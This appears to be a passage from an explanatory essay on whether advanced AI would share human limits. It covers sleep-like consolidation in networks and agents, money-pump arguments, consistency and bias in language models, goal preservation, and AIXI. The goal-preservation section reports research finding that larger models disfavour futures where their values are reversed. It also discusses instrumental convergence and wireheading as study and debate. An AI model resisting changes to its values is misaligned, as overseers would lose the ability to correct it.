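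Without sleep, the network finished with an accuracy of 19.5 per cent, about what it would get by recognising only the last two of the ten digits. With sleep, it reached 48.5 per cent. The researchers ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and also tested what happened if the network could rehearse a few old examples:

| Training | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
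| One task after another | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| With sleep | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| With 0.75% of the old examples | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| With sleep and the old examples | 86.5% | 58.2% |
| All tasks at once | 98.0% | 72.4% |

The gain from sleep shows that some of the apparently lost knowledge was still in the weights, since it could not have come from the random dots. A simpler experiment in the same work helps explain how sleep recovered that knowledge. The network learned two pairs of black-and-white images, one pair after the other, and forgot the first pair only when the images shared more than about 12 pixels. Sleep then weakened the connections from pixels found only in the old images to the neurons for the new ones, so the old images stopped triggering the wrong answer. But even with sleep, the network was far less accurate than when it learned everything together. For digits, keeping less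 than 1% of the old examples helped much more than sleep did.

### Sleep for language models

The word "sleep" now covers several quite different techniques for language models. In *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025), it means preparing for questions before anyone asks them. The model uses its idle time to draw conclusions from background material, such as a set of documents, and to rewrite the material in a more useful form. For example, if the material lists how many parcels each van carries, the model might work out the total in advance.

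On two sets of mathematics problems, this preparation let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on one set and 18 per cent on the other. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing during idle time costs a tenth as much as computing while a user waits. The method helped most when the questions were easy to predict. When models could use the most computation to answer, they did slightly better on the easier set without preparation, perhaps because the prepared notes contained distracting material. The models' weights never changed, so these experiments measure the value of thinking ahead but don't test for catastrophic forgetting.

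Lee and colleagues built sleep into models that combine ordinary attention with a compressed memory of fixed size. When the context window fills up, the model goes over its contents several times, updates the compressed memory, and then clears the window. In one test, the model read rows of 24 ones and zeros and later had to predict what the first digit of each row would be after 32 steps of a fixed rule. Accuracy rose from about 10 per cent, close to guessing, with one pass over the text to above 30 per cent with three or four. The rows were the same length in every case, so the extra computation must have made the difference.

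The benefit was smaller on mathematical word problems. On problems requiring eight operations, extra passes raised one model's accuracy from 35.1 to 38.8 per cent and another's from 21 to 27.2 per cent. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a model allowed to reason first might gain less. The researchers tested how well the models reasoned about text they could no longer see, but not whether learning that text damaged older skills.

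Behrouz and colleagues address forgetting with a model that has several blocks of weights, some of which change often and others rarely. Before new material overwrites a fast block, the model adds a few new weights to a slower one and trains only those, so that the updated model reproduces the old version's outputs. It then "dreams" by generating practice texts from recent material and learning to favour those that improve its performance when it trains on them.

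They tested the consolidation stage on translation from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model had not seen in training. A model that learned them one after the other from its context lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

In another experiment, the model studied 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them without seeing the text again. It scored 31.9 per cent before studying, 32 per cent after ordinary training on the passages, and 46.2 per cent with the full sleep procedure. Without dreaming, the stage in which the model practises the new facts, it scored 36.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from that practice. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material, reached 43.2 per cent. The sleep procedure therefore scored 3 percentage points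 higher than SEAL, compared with 14.2 points higher than ordinary training.

### Agents that tidy their notes

Companies already sell a form of consolidation for agents. Anthropic introduced "dreaming" for its Claude agents in May 2026, and *ChatGPT Now Builds Better Memory by 'Dreaming' Between Chats* (Torres, 2026) describes a similar process at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a dream reads an agent's notes and the records of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set of notes that merges duplicates and replaces outdated information. These products change files, not the model's weights, so they avoid catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense. But an agent can still act on a note that was wrong from the start or has since become wrong.

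An agent with bad notes can do worse than one with no notes. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only ever added to its notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's research in which Claude, playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept walking in circles because it relied on the note. During a dream, it compared the note with the original record of the game and corrected the mistake, and it later got past that part.

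There is less evidence about how much dreaming helps in general. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its own tests, but gives neither the starting rate nor the number of tasks. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean account of Anthropic's later research, has more detail. On a series of database questions, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, though this only measures the value of having notes at all. A more relevant test gave Claude Opus 5 a wiki, a set of linked pages that organises information from many documents. On 25 questions about company documents, the model met 61 per cent of the marking criteria with the wiki and search, and 53 per cent with search alone. The wiki did not clearly help on a task where one document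 usually held the answer, and building it took extra computation.

### Working while another copy sleeps

Defenders of near-perfect reasoning can reply that a machine never has to stop working to consolidate what it has learned. One copy can keep working while another consolidates, and the improved copy can then take over. Anthropic's dreams already run as separate jobs that take a few minutes to a few hours. They never alter the notes they read, so an agent can keep using the old notes until the new ones are ready. Behrouz and colleagues likewise have their model calculate its next update and consolidate what that update would erase before they apply it to the running version.

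This is a good answer to the claim that a machine would need periods of unconsciousness. Replacing a tired upload with a copy saved while it was rested, an idea Sotala credits to Shulman, is less useful here because it also erases whatever the upload has learned since the copy was saved. An uploaded surgeon restarted every evening from Monday morning's copy would stay fresh but would not remember Monday's patients. Someone would have to transfer those memories into the rested copy to keep them, which would again be consolidation.

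Copies that learn separately face a related difficulty when they combine their knowledge. Suppose one copy of the mail filter learns only task A and another learns only task B. The first then has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second has 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding the two sets gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the invoice email scores 0.5 and the prize email −0.5, half of what each should score. The combined filter needs further training on both emails to reach the correct scores. Copies could exchange written notes far more easily, but someone would still have to resolve any contradictions between the notes.

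Running parallel copies therefore removes the idle time but not the computation that consolidation requires. Tadros and colleagues found that a sleep phase took about as much computation as training on one more task. In Lee and colleagues' method, the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, and Anthropic charges for dreams by the amount of text processed. Suppose each of ten machines needs one hour of consolidation for every four hours of work. If they take turns, eight are always working, and a user never has to wait for one to finish consolidating. But the group still does a fifth less work than ten machines that needed no consolidation.

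A superintelligence could probably handle the extra work of consolidation, which may even reduce total computation, as Lin and colleagues found when many questions shared the same background. The delay matters more for the quality of its reasoning, because until consolidation finishes, the working copy relies on notes not yet checked against the latest evidence. The system also has to choose which memories to review and how often, just as it has to choose which records to read.

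### Learning without replay

If a network could learn new tasks without revisiting old ones, it might need little replay. Replay would then be one way to prevent interference, required by some learning methods but not by learning itself. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020) mention one such approach, freezing the connections that matter most for old memories, but say such methods can limit what a network can learn next.

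Another approach, orthogonal weight modification, allows only weight changes that don't alter the network's response to old inputs. After task A, the mail filter's weights for "invoice", "attached" and "prize" are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Task B requires lowering the prize email's score by 1.5, and the filter can do this by raising "invoice" by 0.5, lowering "attached" by 0.5, and lowering "prize" by 1. The first two changes cancel out in the invoice email, so its score stays at 1. The filter reaches the ideal weights of 1, 0 and −1 in a single step, without seeing the invoice email again.

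Tadros and colleagues included this method in their comparison. It reached 77 per cent on the digits, compared with 48.5 per cent for sleep alone, but sleep did better on the photographs, with 44.6 per cent compared with 34.2. Two other methods that use no old data, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, barely improved on ordinary training in either test. So replay is not always necessary in small networks. If a method worked as well without it in a large language model over years of learning, that would be strong evidence that a machine can do without anything like sleep.

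It would still be limited by the network's size. Each task the filter protects reduces the changes it can make for the next one, and three weights can satisfy at most three independent requirements. After that, learning another email will generally make an earlier email's score wrong unless the filter gains more weights. Behrouz and colleagues' model adds weights when it sleeps, which postpones the problem for as long as there is hardware to hold them.

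## Money pumps and whether a capable system must be rational

Irrationality is the last of the four human limits. Faster hardware does not fix it, because a machine that never forgets or tires can still have contradictory preferences. But many theorists expect a capable system to be rational, arguing that anyone who noticed the contradictions could exploit them.

Suppose an agent choosing between three flats compares them two at a time and decides by the most obvious difference. It prefers A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is closer to work, and C to A because C has more rooms. The agent starts with C, and it will pay one unit of money to swap any flat for one it prefers. A dealer offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with the flat it began with and three units less money. Its preferences have not changed, so the dealer can repeat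 the same offers.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the use of such money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. Bales traces the idea to Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to correct themselves. If an agent inspects its own program and finds that it is paying for trades that leave it where it started, it has a reason to fix this whatever its goal, because it could have used the wasted money to pursue that goal.

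Bales breaks the argument into three premises: that money pumps threaten any agent that violates the standard axioms of rational choice, that advanced AI will avoid being exploited in this way, and that knowing this helps us predict what it will do. He rejects all three as stated, but he thinks a weaker version of the argument is sound.

### From four axioms to expected utility

The axioms apply to preferences between prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving an umbrella at home might give someone a 20 per cent chance of staying dry and an 80 per cent chance of getting wet. A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means it either prefers A or is indifferent. The gamble *p*A + (1 − *p*)C gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, where 0 < *p* < 1.

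| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can compare any two prospects |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences never go round in a circle |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C for some *p* and *q* | A high enough chance of A is worth some risk of C, and a low enough chance is not |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C for every *p* and C | Mixing the same chance of C into both prospects does not change which is better |

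By a mathematical result called a representation theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four of these axioms, there is some way of assigning utilities to outcomes under which the agent always chooses the prospect with the highest expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities to choose this way.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. For the system that has to deliver medicine to a hospital by evening, we can set the utility of delivering all 100 doses at 1 and of delivering none at 0. To find the utility of delivering 80 doses for certain, we can offer the system a choice between that and a gamble that delivers all 100 with probability *p* and none otherwise. If it is indifferent when *p* is 0.95, the 80 doses have a utility of 0.95. This system will take the coast road and deliver 80 doses even when the mountain pass has a 90 per cent chance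 of being open, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. A system that counted every dose equally would give 80 doses a utility of 0.8 and take the mountain road. Both satisfy the axioms, which exclude contradictions between preferences but don't determine what an agent should want.

### Which inconsistencies others can exploit

The flats example shows how to exploit an agent that violates transitivity, and a similar trick works on one that violates independence. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee but prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. It has a voucher for tea that is valid only if a coin lands heads, and it pays a penny to swap this for a coffee voucher on the same terms. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets coffee and pays another penny to swap it for tea, so it ends up two pennies poorer with the drink it would have had anyway. If the coin lands tails, it gets no drink,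 as it would have with the original voucher, and is a penny poorer.

It is less clear that an agent loses anything by violating completeness. Suppose it can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and a £100 difference in salary doesn't settle the matter. It might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the Paris job at £100 less. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no argument of this kind shows that an AI must have complete preferences. The agent could, for example, refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up, which would prevent the second swap. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does work for his purpose, which is to model an AI's behaviour rather than to establish how it decides. An agent that keeps the Rome job under this policy behaves as if it had preferred Rome all along.

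Bales's main objection concerns continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it refuses to accept even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and also to avoid a 0.001 per cent risk. Each penny buys a reduction in risk that the agent values, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote well-being that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might promise it infinite value in return for £100, but the AI would have to consider that the swindler may be lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

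Theorists can drop continuity from the model, but the model then constrains behaviour less and may predict less. They can also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales takes seriously.

### Whether pressure for competence removes them

Developers work hard to make AI systems more capable. They keep the best ones and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this effort should tend to remove them.

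Bales replies that some successful institutions have exploitable preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X even when every member is consistent. This happens if three members rank the options as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

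On a three-member board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. Companies with such boards survive fierce competition, so either the inconsistency rarely costs them much or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the cost. The first explanation is plausible, because a cycle appears in only one case in 18 when three people rank three options at random, and a board can stop trading with someone who is draining its money.

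Intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent can notice finer distinctions and form preferences about them, which gives it more preferences to keep consistent.

He also thinks that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. A weakness does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation works in other ways, such as fraud, threats or superior knowledge of a market, and an agent can satisfy all four axioms and still fall victim to them. The effort of making a system immune could instead go into improving its understanding of finance, for example, which might protect its money better. Calculating expected utility exactly is also intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world.

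A system may also have reason to leave a cycle in its preferences alone, which casts doubt on Omohundro's expectation that systems will correct themselves. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor without this cycle. The successor has to lack one of these preferences. If it instead prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The designer prefers C to A, so it will regard this as paying to become worse off.

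This objection works best when the cycle is in the system's ultimate goals. Instrumental reasoning is about means, and mistakes about means can usually be corrected by checking how well each one serves the goal. If the medicine system ranks three routes in a circle, it can estimate how many doses each would deliver and discard any pairwise ranking that conflicts with the estimates. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for instrumental reasoning, the kind that matters most to this question.

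But a system without cyclic preferences can still reason badly. If it gives every route a single score and always picks the highest, its preferences can't be cyclic, however bad the scores are. Money pumps exploit inconsistent preferences, so they wouldn't penalise a system for consistently choosing the slowest road by mistake. To choose actions that work, the system also needs accurate estimates of what those actions will do, which are much harder to produce than a consistent ranking.

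### What the theory predicts

Bales argues that even if an AI satisfied all four axioms, we could not infer anything about what it would do from this alone, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Although it looks like the victim of a money pump, it got exactly what it wanted if it wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

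We therefore have to assume something about the system's goals to make a prediction. We could study current systems and expect later ones to resemble them. We could also assume that an AI's goals will be fairly simple, which would rule out preferring different foods at different moments.

Bales does not dispute that pressure for competence will probably push systems towards approximate rationality. This pressure should be greatest in situations that a system meets often and where exploitation is a serious danger. An AI that lives among people might therefore behave as an expected utility maximiser in most of its dealings with them, a possibility for which Bales cites Yudkowsky. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a related view against critics such as Rohin Shah, who doubt that arguments of this kind show advanced AI will be goal-directed.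 The best evidence so far of how strong the pressure towards rationality is comes from tests of language models.

### Consistent preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time, and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then modelled the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that a model could sometimes answer differently when asked again. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

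P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model will choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles among sets of three outcomes. Random choices would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. The largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. They also valued a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average value of its possible results.

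In another test, the researchers described 20 situations, each with two starting points that could lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting points by where they were likely to lead, as instrumental reasoning requires. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so it probably reflected the connection between each starting point and its likely ending.

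The models were less consistent when they could answer freely. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, they could name any painting in the museum. A perfectly consistent agent would always choose the option to which it had given the highest utility. On questions like this, the largest models did so a little more than 60 per cent of the time.

The low rate of cycles may understate how inconsistent the models are, because the researchers averaged over the two orders of the options before they looked for cycles. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of human-like biases, gives the example of a model that prefers whichever of two products comes first in the question. Averaging makes such a model look indifferent between the products, although its choices depend on their order, which is irrelevant.

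The models' attitude to time is another possible source of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked them to choose between $1,000 immediately and various sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Under hyperbolic discounting, an amount *M* due in *t* months has a present value of

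*M* / (1 + *kt*)

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.1. The agent then prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which is worth only about $982 to it. If both payments are a year further away, it prefers the $1,080, because $1,080 in 13 months is worth about $470 and $1,000 in 12 months is worth about $455. But once the year has passed, it will want the $1,000 again. A dealer who understood this could charge the agent to switch to the later payment and charge it again to switch back.

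Exponential discounting never causes such reversals. It reduces value by the same percentage every month, so delaying both payments equally shrinks their values in the same proportion. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the hyperbolic curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the long term, but they did not test whether the models reverse their choices. If the models do, scale removed one kind of inconsistency from them but brought them closer to another kind found in humans.

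### Human errors from human text

A language model could acquire human errors by learning to predict text well. One common error is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. Suppose the training text contains many estimates by people who had just seen a number that was much too high. The best prediction is that the next person's estimate will also be high, even if the model has enough information to estimate the quantity more accurately. Training rewards the model for matching what a person would write, so a better predictor might reproduce the error more faithfully.

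This weakens one of Sotala's reasons for optimism, that a mind with no evolutionary history of winning allies might lack the biases such a history favours. A language model has no such history, but it learns from people who have one. Later training can also change a model's biases. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and *CogBias* has a separate family for biases that come from this training.

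Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, produced 25 variants of each, and presented every variant at five levels of detail. In one kind of problem, one surgeon has a mortality rate of 11 per cent and another has a success rate of 83 per cent. The first succeeds more often, 89 per cent of the time, but the second sounds better. Across more than 2.8 million responses, models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent. Larger models tended to do better. More detail in the question also reduced most biases, but made models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that had an external cause.

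Some of these answers may be rational. To illustrate one bias, Knipper and colleagues offer a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and they count a preference for the certain 100 as biased. But the axioms allow an agent to value its first 100 coins much more than its second 100, just as they allow the medicine system to prefer 80 certain doses to a gamble on 100. The surgeon example is a better test, because the biased choice there has the lower chance of success.

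If biases come from hasty judgement, more reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. He gave them 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases, and asked every question ten times. He measured how far the average answer moved between the two versions, as a fraction of the answer scale. A score of +0.1 means a shift of one point on an 11-point scale in the direction typical of people, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction.

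Only anchoring clearly resembled the human bias, with a score of +0.163. Framing, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses, scored −0.336, so the models were as inconsistent as people can be, but in the opposite direction. A dealer could exploit either the human pattern or its reverse by describing a gamble one way when selling it and the other way when buying it back. Loss aversion seemed to reverse too, but the result varied so much between scenarios that it could be due to chance.

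Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than comparable models that did not. The models without reasoning were less biased by 0.031 on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either, although the lengths covered a narrow range. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan set, and none of the models averaged more than about 3,400 on any question. Telling models to repeat every number before answering reduced anchoring by 0.015, which is less than a tenth of the effect and could also be chance.

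Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, reached a different conclusion about anchoring. They simulated price negotiations in which the seller, also a language model, tried to anchor the buyer, and found that reasoning models were less susceptible. The results may differ because a negotiation gives a model more reason to question a number than a management problem does. Kraishan's test had too few scenarios to conclude that reasoning never helps.

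The reversed framing effect makes it unlikely that models simply copy human errors. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers may have overcorrected some biases and reversed them. Studies he cites found that later training can both weaken biases and introduce new ones. These findings don't show that a superintelligent system would have the same biases. Its developers might train it mainly on the results of its actions, which would penalise errors that training on human text rewards.

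A machine also has remedies that people lack. It could give a question to a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the misleading number, or ask one copy about gains and another about losses and compare their answers. But it would first have to recognise that the number was irrelevant, or that the question had another form worth trying. Checking every decision this way would multiply the work, so the system would have to judge which decisions needed it.

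### Whether a flawless reasoner would keep its goals

Even flawless reasoning about how to reach its goals does not fully determine what an agent will do. Bostrom expects almost any capable agent to keep its goals unchanged. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* explains the usual argument with a paperclip maximiser that is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips when it decides, so it chooses the goal that will lead to more of them, which is usually its present one.

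In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would agree to change its goal. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal. Changing the goal would now lead to more paperclips than refusing would, so the maximiser agrees.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that even in ordinary cases, rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she chooses not to press it. She works towards the goal on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. On this view, she never neglects the means to a goal she has at the time.

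Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows the wall will stay unfinished if she loses the goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to what she wants. Southan and colleagues accept that it would normally be irrational to give up something she will need later, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself. The failure comes only after she has abandoned the goal, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

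Much of this disagreement depends on what it means to have a goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can either make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow, or make ten today, change its goal overnight to baking cakes, and bake ten cakes tomorrow. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 20 and changing it scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have then, both plans score 20, and it has no reason to prefer either. It might even adopt a goal that is trivially easy to achieve, a form of wireheading.

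Most people who predict that an AI will preserve its goals have the first kind of agent in mind. The four axioms do not require an agent to be of that kind, because they permit both kinds of utility function. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over the whole future has a clear reason to remain an agent that makes them. The timing argument is most convincing for agents whose goals concern only what they will want at the time.

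Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks how likely a rational agent is to keep its desires if we know nothing about them. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In his simplest case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. There are three possible results: *a* with her current desires, *b* with her current desires, and *a* with new desires. She will keep her desires if she most wants either of the first two, so if each result is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she will keep them two times in three.

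The result doesn't conflict with the timing argument, since an agent can usually have reason to do something that rationality doesn't strictly require. Gallow stresses that whether Sia has such a reason depends on the decision she faces. In one of his examples, her only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing that one changes her back. Here changing her goals is the best way to achieve them, so she has no instrumental reason to preserve them.

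Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival or the pursuit of resources, although Sia does favour choices that leave less to chance or give her more choices later. Favouring more choices can be dangerous. Suppose she can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so random desires will tend to favour playing. Critics object that Gallow's simplest models leave out the main reason to expect agents to seek resources, which is that resources gained now will be useful later.

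Real systems do not get their desires at random. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. These ratings are only stated preferences, and the researchers do not claim that the models actively resist changes to their values. People also tend to want to keep their deepest values, and a model trained on their writing could learn this tendency without working out that keeping its values would serve its goals.

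## AIXI, an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation

An agent with consistent preferences still has to work out what its actions will do. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent that does this with unlimited computation, which he later called AIXI. Nobody could run AIXI, but as a mathematical ideal it has none of the four human limits: it remembers everything it has observed, considers every possibility, never contradicts itself and never tires. Any mistakes it made would therefore have to come from something other than these limits.

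In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. They also warn that a system far beyond human level would not be omnipotent.

### Programs, weights and actions

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. It doesn't know how its surroundings work, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes.

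Suppose AIXI faces a machine with a red button and a green button, and each coin the machine pays is one unit of reward. AIXI has pressed red three times and received one coin each time. It discards any program in which neither button ever pays, because such a program does not fit this history. In two of the programs that do fit, red always pays one coin, but green pays nothing in the first, which is 10 bits long, and always pays three coins in the second, which is 12 bits long.

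AIXI gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more trust. The two programs here have weights of 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), so the shorter one counts four times as much. If they were the only programs left, AIXI would give them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent.

It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. With one press left, red is worth 1 coin and green is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it presses red. With ten presses left, it can also use what it learns. One press of green would reveal which program is right, and AIXI could then use the better button every time:

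red every time: 10 × 1 = 10

green first: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2

AIXI therefore tries green. An experiment raises its expected total reward whenever enough time remains to benefit from the result, so AIXI needs no separate rule to make it explore.

The full version covers infinitely many programs and every possible future. Write *h* for a complete history of actions, observations and rewards up to the last step, *m*, and ℓ(*q*) for the length of program *q* in bits. If the present step is *k*, AIXI's choice is

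*w*(*h*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over all programs *q* that produce *h*

*a*ₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *w*(*h*)

The second line is easiest to read from the right. It adds up the rewards in one possible history from now until the end, then multiplies the total by the combined weight of the programs that would produce that history. Each Σ adds up the results for everything AIXI might observe at one step. Each "max" chooses the best action at that step, given what AIXI will have observed by then, and "argmax" picks the action to take now. This is expected utility again, with reward as the utility and probabilities based on program lengths.

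### Why nobody can run it

Calculating *w*(*h*) requires knowing which programs produce *h*. The only general way to find out is to run them, but some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A computer could run more programs for longer, and its estimates of the weights would rise towards the true values, but it could never determine how much weight was still missing. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) therefore calls practical approximations a key area of interest. An early approximation, by Joel Veness and colleagues, learned to play tic-tac-toe and a simplified version of Pac-Man.

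*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a computable version of AIXI called AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most time *t* per step. Unlike AIXI's programs, which describe the surroundings, each of these outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring. A program could be selected just because its estimate is too high, so AIXI*tl* first searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate. At each step it runs all of these and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no other program within the limits can give a higher estimate if a short enough proof shows that the program never overestimates.

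Each step takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* computation, because there are about 2^*l* programs to run. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but when *l* is 1,000 there are about 10^301 programs to run. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had run 10^20 programs a second since the Big Bang, they would have run fewer than 10^118 in total. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

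Hutter uses codebreaking to show the difference between having enough information and having enough time. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public number, which is the product of two large primes, but decrypting the message requires the primes. A program that finds the primes by trying divisors one by one, and then decrypts the message, is very short. AIXI would therefore give it a large weight and need few examples to learn the task. Decryption is easy for AIXI by Hutter's measure of efficiency, which counts how much experience it needs and ignores the computation. AIXI*tl* has to do the computation, and Hutter concludes that no practical amount of preparation would be enough to find the primes.

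### A prior that prevents learning

Even with unlimited computation, a bad starting assumption could mislead AIXI. A rule that takes 10 bits to write in one programming language may take 500 in another, so the choice of language determines AIXI's prior, the probabilities it starts with. If AIXI only had to predict a sequence that some program generates, the choice would matter little, because changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that also chooses actions has no such guarantee.

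Suppose one language has a very short program under which red pays one coin, but the first press of green stops all payments for ever. AIXI gives this program a probability of 90 per cent, and the two earlier programs share the rest in the same proportion as before, with 8 and 2 per cent. With ten presses left, pressing green first is now worth

0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.32

Pressing red every time is still worth 10, so AIXI presses red and receives a coin. All three programs predicted that coin, so their probabilities stay the same and AIXI makes the same choice next time. It never presses green, even if green would pay three coins. A longer life doesn't change this, because AIXI would always value trying green at only about a seventh as much as pressing red.

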